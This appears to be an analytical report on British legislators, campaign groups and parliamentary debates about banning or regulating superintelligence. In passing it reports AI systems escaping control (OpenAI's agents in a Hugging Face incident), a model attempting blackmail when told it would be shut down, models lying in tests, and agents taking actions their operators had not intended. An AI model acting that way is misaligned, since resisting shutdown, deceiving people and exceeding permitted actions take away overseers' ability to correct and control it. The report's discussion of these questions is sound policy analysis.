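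Most legislators who signed on to ControlAI's campaign did not go on to make a public declaration. In April 2026 ControlAI had 120 supporters and had counted 21 declarations, about one for every six supporters, and a single member could have made several. The campaign used about three full-time staff out of a total of 9 to 15. Over 16 months, that is four years of staff time, or 31 signatures per staff-year. ControlAI says only that its budget was small, so the cost per signature cannot be calculated.

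Any percentage should also compare signatories with the membership of the same legislatures. The version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* with 120 names lists 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of devolved legislatures, who have no vote on laws passed at Westminster. Some of the 32 may no longer hold a seat, because Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the May count. Lgonza and the co-author put ControlAI's share at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but they seem to have divided all 125 signatories by the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses at Westminster. Only 93 of the signatories sat there, which makes the share about 6.6%. The 44 named MPs were just under 7% of the Commons.

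In August the campaign's home page, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, still gave the British total as "over 125". The group then asked legislators for something harder, and in September more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter urging Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. Fewer people signed the letter than the 93 who had signed the statement, and the two lists overlap only in part, since Baroness Benjamin signed the letter but was not among the 120 named supporters. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

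### Constituents' emails and opinion polls

ControlAI's website also has a tool for writing to representatives. By April 2026 more than 30,000 people had used it to send over 200,000 messages, most of them in the United States. The group's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them British. About 2% of subscribers contact a legislator when ControlAI asks them to, which in Britain would mean around 1,000 people, or one or two per constituency.

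British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May, and the evaluation attributes only five to ten signatures to them. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two ControlAI briefings per signature. The comparison probably understates the emails' effect a little, because García Martínez found that messages from constituents made MPs take more notice of the subject, and some of those MPs may have signed after a meeting. Emails also take far less staff time than briefings. ControlAI has since set up local chapters, and about 2,000 supporters have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks.

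Polls help in the same way, by suggesting to legislators that voters care. García Martínez takes to meetings a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 79% of respondents supported a British AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. These are large majorities, but respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a safety rule in a survey, and neither figure shows how many people would change their vote over it. The poll figures also don't measure support for a ban on superintelligence, so they are better evidence of support for the statement, which asks for regulation, than for the bill.

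### Protest and quiet advice

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023 to call for a pause in frontier AI development, relies much more on volunteers, who write to their representatives, ask for meetings and protest in the street. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) reported that about 20 people protested outside the technology department in London that May, and quoted a leader who described the group's methods as "very moderate". A protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 in February 2026, when PauseAI marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with a new group called Pull the Plug.

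News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported hundreds of people at the march to Downing Street on 21 November 2026, while ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) reported roughly 1,000. Either turnout would be small for a London march, but far larger than PauseAI could gather two years earlier.

PauseAI's British branch has also recruited legislators. In August 2025 it published an open letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Lord Browne and Baroness Kidron signed both this letter and ControlAI's statement. Supporting the letter required less speculation than supporting the statement, because anyone could compare the model's release date with the date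 of its safety report, whatever they believed about superintelligence. But the letter was addressed to a company, which could reject the accusation without changing what it did.

Other organisations try to influence the same people through research and advice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which proposed a dedicated AI regulator in July 2026, publishes studies and recommendations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, advises government on extreme risks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) trains people who then take jobs where decisions are made. According to its annual report, its alumni went to AISI, the US Senate and Google DeepMind, among other places, in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, rules out lobbying and policy advocacy in *Our funding*, though it will tell a government how many developers a proposed compute threshold would cover.

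A minister who wants a workable bill needs that kind of help more than another signature. But its effect is much harder to trace, because officials who take a clause from a think tank's report seldom say so, and a former fellow's advice inside AISI leaves no public record. Any comparison based on countable results will therefore favour groups like ControlAI.

### How one evaluation compared the campaign with others

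Lgonza and a co-author examined whether ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months were unusual. They compared the campaign with eight other British campaigns that differed in method, size and subject, looking at how fast each had recruited, how many staff it had used, and what advantages it had at the start. The data on ControlAI came from its impact report, website and staff.

| Campaign and starting year | People recruited | Period | Staff on parliamentary work | What it asked for |
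|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | 125 legislators | 16 months | about 3 | Signing a statement on AI |
| Zero Hour (2020) | 246 MPs and peers | about 5.5 years | 1–2 | Backing a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge (2011) | 87 MPs | about 1 year | 3–5 | Backing a referendum on the EU |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | 130+ at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Joining a caucus |
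| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | about 50 | about 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | Signing letters against net zero policies |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign (2025) | 1,152 councillors | about 2 months | 1–3 | Signing an online pledge |
| Greenpeace (2023) | 223,737 voters | about 1 year | unknown | Pledging to vote on climate |
| Results UK (1986) | 375+ | 40 years | 6–8 | Joining all-party groups |
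| The Big Ask (2005) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signing a motion for a climate law |

They calculated that ControlAI had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each member of its parliamentary staff. Only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign, matched that speed, and both had more resources. Unlike ControlAI, all eight campaigns had started with some advantage, such as politically connected founders, a famous supporter or an established organisation behind them. They concluded that one-to-one briefing was a highly efficient way to recruit legislators, and that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

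The two evaluators disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded, and that ControlAI could comment on their draft. They also list five limitations. They cannot separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people using it. Many campaigns collect signatures but stall before they change policy. Some legislators might have reached similar views anyway. The evaluators did not search exhaustively for earlier coalitions of this kind, so they cannot be sure this was the first. Fast recruitment is also weak evidence that support is deep or will survive an election.

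The arithmetic has further problems. The People's Pledge counted only MPs and recruited 87 in a year. ControlAI's total includes peers and devolved members, and it recruited about 35 MPs a year. Excluding devolved members, ControlAI recruited about 70 people a year at Westminster, or 23 for each member of staff. Zero Hour recruited about 45 a year with one or two staff, or between 22 and 45 for each. On that measure, ControlAI was no more efficient than Zero Hour, which the evaluators considered its closest equivalent. The evaluators also counted from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Adding those three months would lower ControlAI's overall rate from 94 a year to about 79.

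The choice of campaigns also limits the comparison. All eight were well known and fairly successful, and two recruited councillors or voters, who are much more numerous than MPs. ControlAI's lack of advantages also looks overstated. The governing party had already promised the regulation proposed in the statement, the heads of the AI companies had signed the warning it cites, and the YouGov poll showed wide support for rules. These corrections leave a more modest finding, that three people without connections recruited legislators at a respectable pace on a subject most of those legislators knew little about.

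The other campaigns also suggest that MPs' signatures have little effect on whether a bill becomes law. Zero Hour has the support of 192 MPs, more than four times as many as ControlAI, but its bill has not become law. The Big Ask asked MPs only to sign a motion, which commits them to very little. Still, 412 signed, about 200,000 people wrote letters, and a climate bill was in the government's programme within 18 months. The evaluators acknowledge that the campaigns that changed the law also built mass support outside Parliament.

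### What would have happened without the campaign

Some of ControlAI's supporters were worried about advanced AI before the group contacted them. Lord Ravensdale and Lord Browne had spoken about it in the Lords in July 2023, and Lord Clement-Jones had attacked the government's white paper that year. Viscount Camrose, who defended the white paper as minister, signed after leaving office, when he no longer had to follow the government's line. García Martínez also mentions outside causes, notably the visible speed of AI development and the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which led some members to doubt that existing law was adequate.

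Events in the summer of 2026 can't explain the signatures, though, because ControlAI had 125 of them by 5 May and the Hugging Face incident did not become public until July. The evaluators add that Britain, where ControlAI had worked longest, was the only country where so many legislators had acknowledged extinction risk. But Britain had also hosted the first AI safety summit and created AISI, so its legislators had other reasons to be ahead. Better evidence comes from Canada, where a single ControlAI employee used the same method and more than 30 lawmakers had given their support by August 2026.

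The campaign probably prompted most of the signatures. Its role in Sobel's amendment and bill is clearer, since it helped write the amendment and drafted the bill. Such preparation can be useful later. The amendment on shutting down data centres was on the order paper four months before OpenAI's agents escaped, and in September Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords.

There is much less evidence that the campaign changed what the government does. ControlAI briefed the Prime Minister's office, but ministers still rejected both the ban and the "kill switch", Mondaq reported. Burnham's call for urgent regulation came after an AI-enabled cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to ETV Bharat. In the United States, ControlAI had barely more than one person briefing Congress. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*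 reports that the Hugging Face incident prompted Senator Josh Hawley to send OpenAI 16 questions. Incidents also bring volunteers to protest groups. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone.

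ControlAI's plan, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, argues that the main obstacle to a ban is ignorance, and that a single honest conversation is often enough to win someone over. Miotti and colleagues estimate, "mostly by gut feeling", that $50 million a year would give them about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban, and $500 million about 30%. On a forum copy of the plan, one commenter asked why the 30% figure was not 3%, or 0.3%. Another objected that the obstacle was conflicting interests, which information does not remove. ControlAI answers that almost nobody, in any party or country, wants to gamble on extinction once they understand the risk. British ministers have now heard the argument and turned down the bill, which gives the objection some force. Backbenchers are easier to persuade partly because they don't have to find the money, manage relations with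 Washington or answer to companies that might invest elsewhere.

### Objections to the campaign

About half of the people ControlAI briefed declined to sign, so members do not treat a signature as a mere courtesy, even if, as critics complain, it carries no risk for them. Signatures can also reveal more than votes. mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou* explains that the civic technology charity now lists what MPs have signed because signatures show where individual members differ. Voting records within a party look much alike, since parties instruct their members how to vote on most important questions. The September letter was a stronger test than the statement, because it committed signatories to a particular bill that their own leaders might oppose. None of them has yet had to vote for the bill against their party's instructions.

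Critics also question how these groups are funded. City AM named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among ControlAI's backers. In its funding plan, the group invites individual gifts of $100,000 or more and says it cannot handle smaller donations, so it depends on a few rich people. Its American arm is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised another safety group for using this legal form while demanding openness from AI companies. Pull the Plug has an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry.

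The quieter organisations share some funders with the campaign groups. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Tallinn as the funder for a recommended $565,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. GovAI's *Conflict of interest* policy names the organisation's main funders and directs staff with a conflict to withdraw from the decision, a practice that campaign groups could copy.

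ControlAI's defenders reply that the AI industry has far more access. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry, and about one with ControlAI. In the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. These figures cover only meetings with ministers, while ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, who don't have to publish their meetings, so the two sides' access can't be compared directly. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that Parliament hears only from people who fear AI. But the industry's lobbying doesn't justify a campaign keeping its own donors private.

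A more serious worry is that one view of risk pushes out the others. ControlAI intends this, and Miotti and colleagues count it as a failure if its staff spend time promoting concerns about jobs, AI ethics or autonomous weapons. They think that a vague dislike of AI leads to weak laws, and that only a clear fear of extinction will make governments accept the drawbacks of a ban. A member with no research staff may therefore get a first proper explanation of AI from people who have already decided what the answer is. García Martínez tells legislators honestly who has signed the extinction warning, but she also assumes that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, and researchers disagree about that.

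So far the campaign does not seem to have narrowed what its supporters care about. Baroness Berger, who has led the call to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that her idea of success also includes serious investment in British AI. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer that campaigners do not have to choose between present harms and less likely catastrophes. At the February march, musicians and people worried about work walked alongside those who feared extinction. These issues compete more directly inside Parliament, where committee hearings and debating slots are scarce and time given to superintelligence is not available for deepfakes or automated hiring.

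## What peers and MPs said when they debated superintelligence

MPs debated AI safety for 90 minutes in Westminster Hall on 10 December 2025, discussing superintelligence alongside chatbots, scams and pirated novels. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP and an engineer, opened the debate. Parallel Parliament (2025) records that he wanted to talk about AI systems that could directly harm or kill people, including by escaping human control. He quoted warnings from the researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and described models that had deceived people in tests. He said that a sandwich faced more regulation than an AI company, and asked for an AI bill and perhaps an AI select committee.

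Twelve backbenchers followed, with three minutes each. Sarah Russell talked about models that suggest lower fees for women than for men, Jim Shannon about criminals who clone relatives' voices, and Chris Evans about novelists whose books had gone into training data without payment. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, doubted that anyone could regulate a technology, and compared the attempt to regulating the wheel instead of the car. Only Ben Lake, of Plaid Cymru, called for a ban. He wanted superintelligence banned worldwide until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely, and a British summit to bring in the United States and China.

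Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, replied that it was naive at best to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use and that AISI had tested over 30 models. He mentioned talks at the G7, the OECD and the United Nations but did not respond to the idea of a prohibition. Anneliese Dodds had asked whether an AI bill would make companies evaluate frontier models before release, and Narayan said the government did not speculate on legislation.

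### The MI5 warning in the Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax cited a speech by Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, in the text of a question to the government. McCallum had referred to "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human control, and Fairfax asked what ministers were doing about them. No MP had mentioned the speech when MPs debated superintelligence two months after McCallum gave it.

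Fairfax's own requests went well beyond that sentence. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he wanted the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain, seek an international agreement to prohibit it and publicly acknowledge that it could cause extinction. He thought there might be only five years left to act. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, feared there was less time. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative like Fairfax, also backed a prohibition until somebody knew how to control such a system.

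Other peers worried about losing control in different ways. Baroness Kidron pointed to a £240 million defence contract with the American company Palantir, and argued that Britain was coming to depend on systems it could neither inspect nor abandon. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that large language models would ever reach human-level intelligence. She described a power cut that had just hit 45,000 households in Berlin, and asked what would happen to AI flood forecasts if the electricity or the data failed.

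Lord Leong, replying for the government, agreed that advanced AI had become a matter of national security. He took McCallum's warning to be about responsibility, not science fiction. He pointed to AISI's testing and to a fund of up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced systems controllable, but did not take up any of Fairfax's three requests. Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether regulating AI only at the point of use let its developers escape regulation. Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. He later told Kidron that he personally doubted one bill could cover everything.

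McCallum's warning gave peers a source inside the state, with no AI models to sell. Earlier warnings had come mostly from researchers and from company heads, whom Baroness Stowell had suspected of exaggerating to obtain favourable rules. Baroness Harding, a Conservative and former telecoms executive, included "the head of MI5 no less" when she listed those who feared that the technology could get out of control. The security framing also suited peers whose experience was in government and intelligence rather than technology. Baroness Foster, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland, spoke in both January debates, and Baroness Neville-Jones, who once chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, joined the second.

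It is uncertain how much of this was due to McCallum's warning. ControlAI had also helped several speakers, only four of the twelve peers who spoke before Leong mentioned the warning, and nobody cited it in the debate on a moratorium three weeks later. Security arguments also did not always favour restraint. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) predicted that governments would accept costlier restrictions once they saw AI as a security problem, but Spencer had already used national security as a reason to develop AI faster, and Kidron had used it as a reason to buy less American AI.

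### The call for a moratorium

Questions about superintelligence became frequent in January. On 22 January Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, asked for a timetable for legislation, and Leong began his reply by describing the work of existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Four days later Lord Hunt, also Labour, asked how the government planned to regulate superintelligence development. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, said that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable (Parallel Parliament). Another peer pointed out in the same exchange that AI research could be done practically anywhere (Westminster Brief).

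On 29 January Hunt secured a short debate on whether the government would propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. Ten peers spoke before the minister and took different positions (transcript, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

| Speaker | Party | View of a moratorium | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt | Labour | For | Competition drives companies to take risks they admit to |
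| Lord Strasburger | Liberal Democrat | For | The chance of catastrophe is too high to accept |
| Bishop of Hereford | Bishop | For | Machines may have intelligence without wisdom or love |
| Baroness Foster | Non-affiliated | For | Governments waited too long over social media |
| Lord Clement-Jones | Liberal Democrat | For | Nobody can control a system smarter than people |
| Baroness Neville-Jones | Conservative | Desirable, but impossible for now | The United States would obstruct it |
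| Lord Tarassenko | Crossbench | Against | Nobody could enforce it |
| Lord Patel | Crossbench | Against | Moratoriums do not work, and AI brings benefits |
| Lord Stevenson | Labour | Against | Governments should not suppress discovery |
| Lord Markham | Conservative | Against a one-sided halt | Hostile states and terrorists would carry on |

Party was a poor guide to members' positions. Hunt and Stevenson disagreed though both were Labour, and Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, disagreed with fellow Conservatives Fairfax and Goldsmith. Among the crossbenchers, Cass agreed with almost everything Fairfax said, while Tarassenko and Patel rejected a moratorium. Front-bench responsibility was a somewhat better guide. Labour's ministers would not endorse a moratorium, and the Conservative spokesmen, Spencer and Markham, argued against one. Viscount Camrose, who closed the 8 January debate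 for the Conservatives, asked for an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) and more international coordination, but not a ban. Clement-Jones was the exception, supporting a prohibition while speaking for the Liberal Democrats.

Lloyd replied that Britain would be safest if it became a leader in developing and deploying AI, because its resilience depended on being competitive. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) described this as the government's way of dismissing the proposal. Lloyd said ministers were prepared to take further action, but would not speculate about a law.

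Baroness Berger, from Labour, raised the subject again on 3 February, asking when the government expected superintelligence to arrive and how it would affect the country. In the exchange, published on Parallel Parliament (2026), Leong said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that it was "expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years", which overstated what he had said. She then asked when the government would regulate, since companies had repeatedly broken their safety pledges. Leong promised to legislate carefully where necessary. Viscount Colville asked whether Britain might copy California and make developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Leong responded by talking about investment and skills.

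### How strong is the case for stopping?

Nobody in these debates said that a method of controlling superintelligence exists, and Clement-Jones said there was none. Ritchie had quoted OpenAI's view that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them, and that this needed more technical work. Those who opposed a moratorium were only hopeful. Patel thought control could not be beyond human ingenuity. Markham wanted almost unlimited spending on checking whether models were aligned and on finding out whether developers could build kill switches into them. The government's research fund exists because the problem is unsolved.

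The best argument for a moratorium does not need an exact estimate of the danger. If developers cannot show that they could control a system, they are imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Patel preferred to regulate step by step, as people learned more. That works if people can still correct a system after finding a fault in it. Clement-Jones argued that they could not correct a superintelligence, because nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator.

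The probabilities that speakers quoted suggest that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they don't show that anyone has measured it. Fairfax cited an estimate of 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for the chance that AI destroys humanity. Strasburger gave a range of 5 to 20% for an existential catastrophe, and Mohamed quoted Hinton as putting the threat above 50%. Strasburger said that even 1% would be unthinkable in aviation. But aviation engineers can check their figures against millions of flights, and no comparable record exists for superintelligence.

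Some of the other evidence concerned misuse rather than loss of control. Mohamed, Foster and Clement-Jones all cited a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work under the direction of a Chinese state-sponsored group. Goldsmith's example, of a model that tried blackmail when told it would be shut down, was more relevant to loss of control, but it came from an experiment.

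By the autumn, the Hugging Face incident was one of several real cases. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to the Commons on 7 September, described several incidents over the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported incidents. People had set the tasks, then left the agents to work for hours or days and decide how to proceed. These agents were not superintelligent, but supporters of a moratorium could now cite real incidents as well as experiments.

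Supporters of a moratorium also had to show that countries could agree on one. Hunt pointed to nuclear disarmament during the Cold War and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of countries have ratified. Clement-Jones cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and said every country had signed it within two years. In fact only a couple of dozen countries signed at first, and universal ratification took until 2009, though the protocol is still an encouraging example.

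These treaties restricted things that already existed. Inspectors could count missiles and visit chemical plants, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Superintelligence is a level of ability that no system has yet reached, and the equipment that might produce it also runs ordinary AI services. The treaties show that rivals can accept limits in tense times, as Hunt said, but they don't provide a model for checking compliance with a limit on superintelligence.

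Harding had suggested a closer parallel on 8 January. In the early 1980s Mary Warnock chaired a committee on human fertilisation and embryology, which proposed that research on human embryos should stop at 14 days. At the time scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days, so the committee was proposing a limit that nobody could yet reach. The rule has lasted 40 years. Hunt used the example to support his moratorium, while Harding and Tarassenko used it to support a commission that would consult widely before anyone wrote a law. The example supports setting a limit early, but it doesn't show what the limit should be. Britain could enforce the 14-day rule in its own laboratories without waiting for other countries, whereas a British ban on superintelligence would not bind the American and Chinese companies most likely to build it.

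### How strong is the case for carrying on?

Patel gave the main examples of benefits a moratorium might hold back, which were faster work on disease, new energy sources and climate change. He also mentioned AI's success in predicting the shapes of proteins. Tarassenko had already explained why that example is a weak objection to Hunt's proposal. AlphaFold, the system that made the predictions, is superhuman at one narrow task, so a moratorium on superintelligence in general would not affect it. The effect is harder to judge for general-purpose models, because researchers may use a model for medicine while its developer is trying to make it smarter than people. A halt would then delay some benefits, and how many depends on what lawmakers prohibit.

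Several peers doubted that superintelligence was near. Tarassenko used a Google DeepMind scale that runs from level 1, equal to an unskilled person, to level 5, better than everyone. He placed general AI at level 1 and expected the next generation of models to reach level 2. On 3 February Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said that most experts expected AI to reach or exceed human level between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". But in the same exchange Tarassenko told peers that the *International AI Safety Report*, published that day, had found general-purpose AI improving faster than anticipated. He asked for an expert group to look into the consequences.

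This argument has weakened since then. Narayan's September statement cited AISI tests in which the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the newest models well ahead of that trend. In October he told a press conference that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of superintelligence", according to LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*. He was speaking as a politician, not reporting a measurement, but his government would now find it awkward to argue that superintelligence is remote. Even if it were, the 14-day rule shows that remoteness is not a complete answer.

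Markham made the most serious objection. He said that nuclear weapons need enormous facilities that other countries can see, yet North Korea still built them, and that superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide. He believed that whoever built it first would probably take everything, so he feared Western companies building it less than a halt in the West that left North Korea or al-Qaeda free to continue.

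Part of this argument does not apply to Hunt's proposal, which was for an international moratorium, not a unilateral one. Markham also seems to have underestimated what it takes to build frontier AI. Goldsmith had told peers three weeks earlier that the most advanced systems need massive data centres filled with state-of-the-art chips, which are made using scarce, specialised machines. Governments can monitor that supply chain. A terrorist group might steal or misuse a powerful model, but it is much less likely to build one than a large company or a major state.

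The objection is stronger for the major states. Neville-Jones, who would have liked a moratorium, expected the United States to block one for as long as Donald Trump was president. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said at Davos in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. Hunt wanted to take him at his word, but nobody has yet managed to meet that condition.

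Tarassenko called a moratorium unenforceable after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, though he did not explain why, and Strasburger admitted that enforcing one would be harder than agreeing it. Inspectors could probably find a large data centre and count its chips, but they could not tell from the count whether a model trained there would be superintelligent. A treaty would therefore have to limit something measurable, such as training computation, and governments would have to tighten the limit as developers learned to train more capable models with less computation. The difficulty of enforcement is a strong reason to doubt that a complete ban could come quickly, but a weaker reason to refuse to start talks.

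The argument from rivalry also assumes that the winner of the race could control what it built. Losing to a hostile state would then be a disaster, but without that control, a win by Britain or its allies would be a disaster too. Hunt came close to saying this when he argued that no country, including America and China, had an interest in losing control of its military systems or infrastructure. Markham accepted that misaligned AI was dangerous and hoped that research would supply a kill switch. His case depends more on that research succeeding before anyone builds superintelligence than on who is ahead.

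### From a moratorium to an AI bill

By the summer, peers were debating ordinary legislation again. In the Commons on 20 May, an MP had asked what would replace voluntary commitments, given warnings of existential risk. The minister pointed to rules at the point of use and new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. On 4 June, Lord Holmes, a Conservative, asked the government how it assessed the case for an AI bill covering every sector. He wanted common principles in law, a responsible officer for AI in businesses, and labels to address intellectual property disputes.

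Most speakers wanted some kind of law, but they proposed different ones. Parallel Parliament (2026) records Baroness Alexander, from Labour, asking for compulsory testing of high-risk AI before deployment, and Lord Harper, a Conservative, proposing a short bill that would make existing regulators apply a set of principles. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, preferred a single regulator. Tarassenko wanted to make AISI an independent statutory body so that no future government could close it overnight. Harding again asked for a Warnock-style commission and said that banning the technology was a really bad idea.

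Peers drew opposite lessons from Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities that AISI had tested and Anthropic had by then released only to selected partners. Lord Young, a Conservative, thought the limited release proved that companies had a commercial reason to put safety first, and warned that more rules would favour large firms over new ones. Lord Watson, from Labour, had already warned that the next developer might be less careful. Young's argument depended on one company's decision, and three months later Anthropic did not restrict the release of Mythos 5.1 in the same way.

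Watson also quoted McCallum, and warned that people could lose control once AI began developing more AI by itself. Lord Rees, the astronomer, thought talk of human extinction might be exaggerated. He was more worried about a breakdown or act of sabotage that spread through electricity grids and the internet, and noted that cyber criminals are much harder to find than a bomb factory. Markham, who opposed a cross-sector regulator, recalled how a small Spanish army with better technology had defeated the Aztecs, and took this as a reason to stay ahead. Lord Ravensdale had used the same conquest in 2023 to illustrate the danger of superintelligence.

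Harper asked Lloyd why the government had dropped its promise of binding regulation. She answered that AI was a general-purpose technology and that regulators understood their own sectors. Both were already true when Labour made the promise, so she did not explain what had changed.

### The Commons chamber takes up the subject

Until November 2026, the Commons had discussed AI safety at length only in Westminster Hall. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) announced a debate for the evening of 26 October, but Lake described the one he led on 19 November as the first in the chamber on regulating advanced AI. In *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), he cited incidents that summer in which AI systems had hacked companies and breached government systems, and a warning from an engineer who had recently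 left Anthropic. He wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems and restrictions on developing superintelligence. He also asked the government to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek international regulation.

Eleven days later Burnham told a committee of MPs that he would use the presidency to seek an agreement on keeping AI under human control. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reported that he wanted people to be able to intervene when systems go wrong, developers to disclose risks and report incidents promptly, and independent experts to check how companies manage those risks. Lake welcomed the commitment, although Burnham's proposals would let companies keep trying to build superintelligence.

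## How select committees turned evidence into demands for a law

In the debates on superintelligence, most members had a few minutes to speak and could question only a minister. Select committees can question researchers and companies directly, for an hour or more, and then have to agree on what to recommend. Between July 2025 and November 2026, two of them took evidence on AI, and both concluded that Britain needed an AI law and a new regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights began with discrimination and privacy and took up superintelligence later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was responding to a series of incidents and warnings in the summer of 2026.

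### What the human rights committee heard

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House, opened an inquiry in July 2025 into what regulation might safeguard human rights as companies developed AI and people used it. It took written evidence until 5 September, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Much of what it heard concerned systems already in use. In November, for example, Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, said a recent data law had "decimated" people's protections against automated decisions, Computer Weekly reported.

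Members could not count on Labour's promised AI bill to deal with such problems. In evidence from October 2025 published by UK Parliament, a witness said the consultation on the bill had reportedly been delayed until the new year. The government had said the bill was about "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

On 17 December the committee questioned two American professors about the longer term. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, researches AI safety. Ethan Mollick, of the Wharton School, studies how AI affects work and education. Their evidence appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), a transcript that neither the witnesses nor the members had had a chance to correct.

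Baroness Lawrence asked whether big technology companies could regulate themselves, and both men said no. Mollick said that the companies want to grow and make money, and that even a well-meaning developer can't foresee all the effects of such a general technology. He said the people behind ChatGPT had no idea it would disrupt education. Yampolskiy thought good intentions would make no difference, because the companies did not know how to control what they were building. He said none of them had published a paper, a patent or even a rigorous blog post explaining how to control a superintelligent system. In tests, models had already lied, tried to escape and attempted blackmail, and he said companies typically released them anyway with a report of the problems.

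The two arguments lead to different laws. If the problem is that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, a government needs a regulator that notices harm early and reacts quickly. But even a quick reaction may come too late if nobody can control the system at all.

Lord Murray asked both witnesses what they expected over the next ten years, and how certain they were. Yampolskiy said prediction markets, where people bet on future events, pointed to human-level AI between 2027 and 2030. He thought a 90% chance was reasonable and expected recursive self-improvement to follow soon after. Mollick was more sceptical about superintelligence, but he told the committee that forecasters had underestimated AI before. In 2022, he said, the best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders gave it 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and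 OpenAI both reached gold standard in 2025. That error counts against a policy that depends on having years of warning, although one bad forecast does not prove that the next will also be too cautious.

Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had just received an unsolicited copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence. He asked the witnesses to rate their concern from one to ten. Yampolskiy answered "Eleven", and Mollick said five but told members not to let that discourage them from listening to "the 11s". Yampolskiy later remarked that they averaged about eight. The committee could not base a law on that number, but the witnesses' shared view that companies should not be left to regulate themselves was more useful, because it did not depend on how likely either man thought a catastrophe was.

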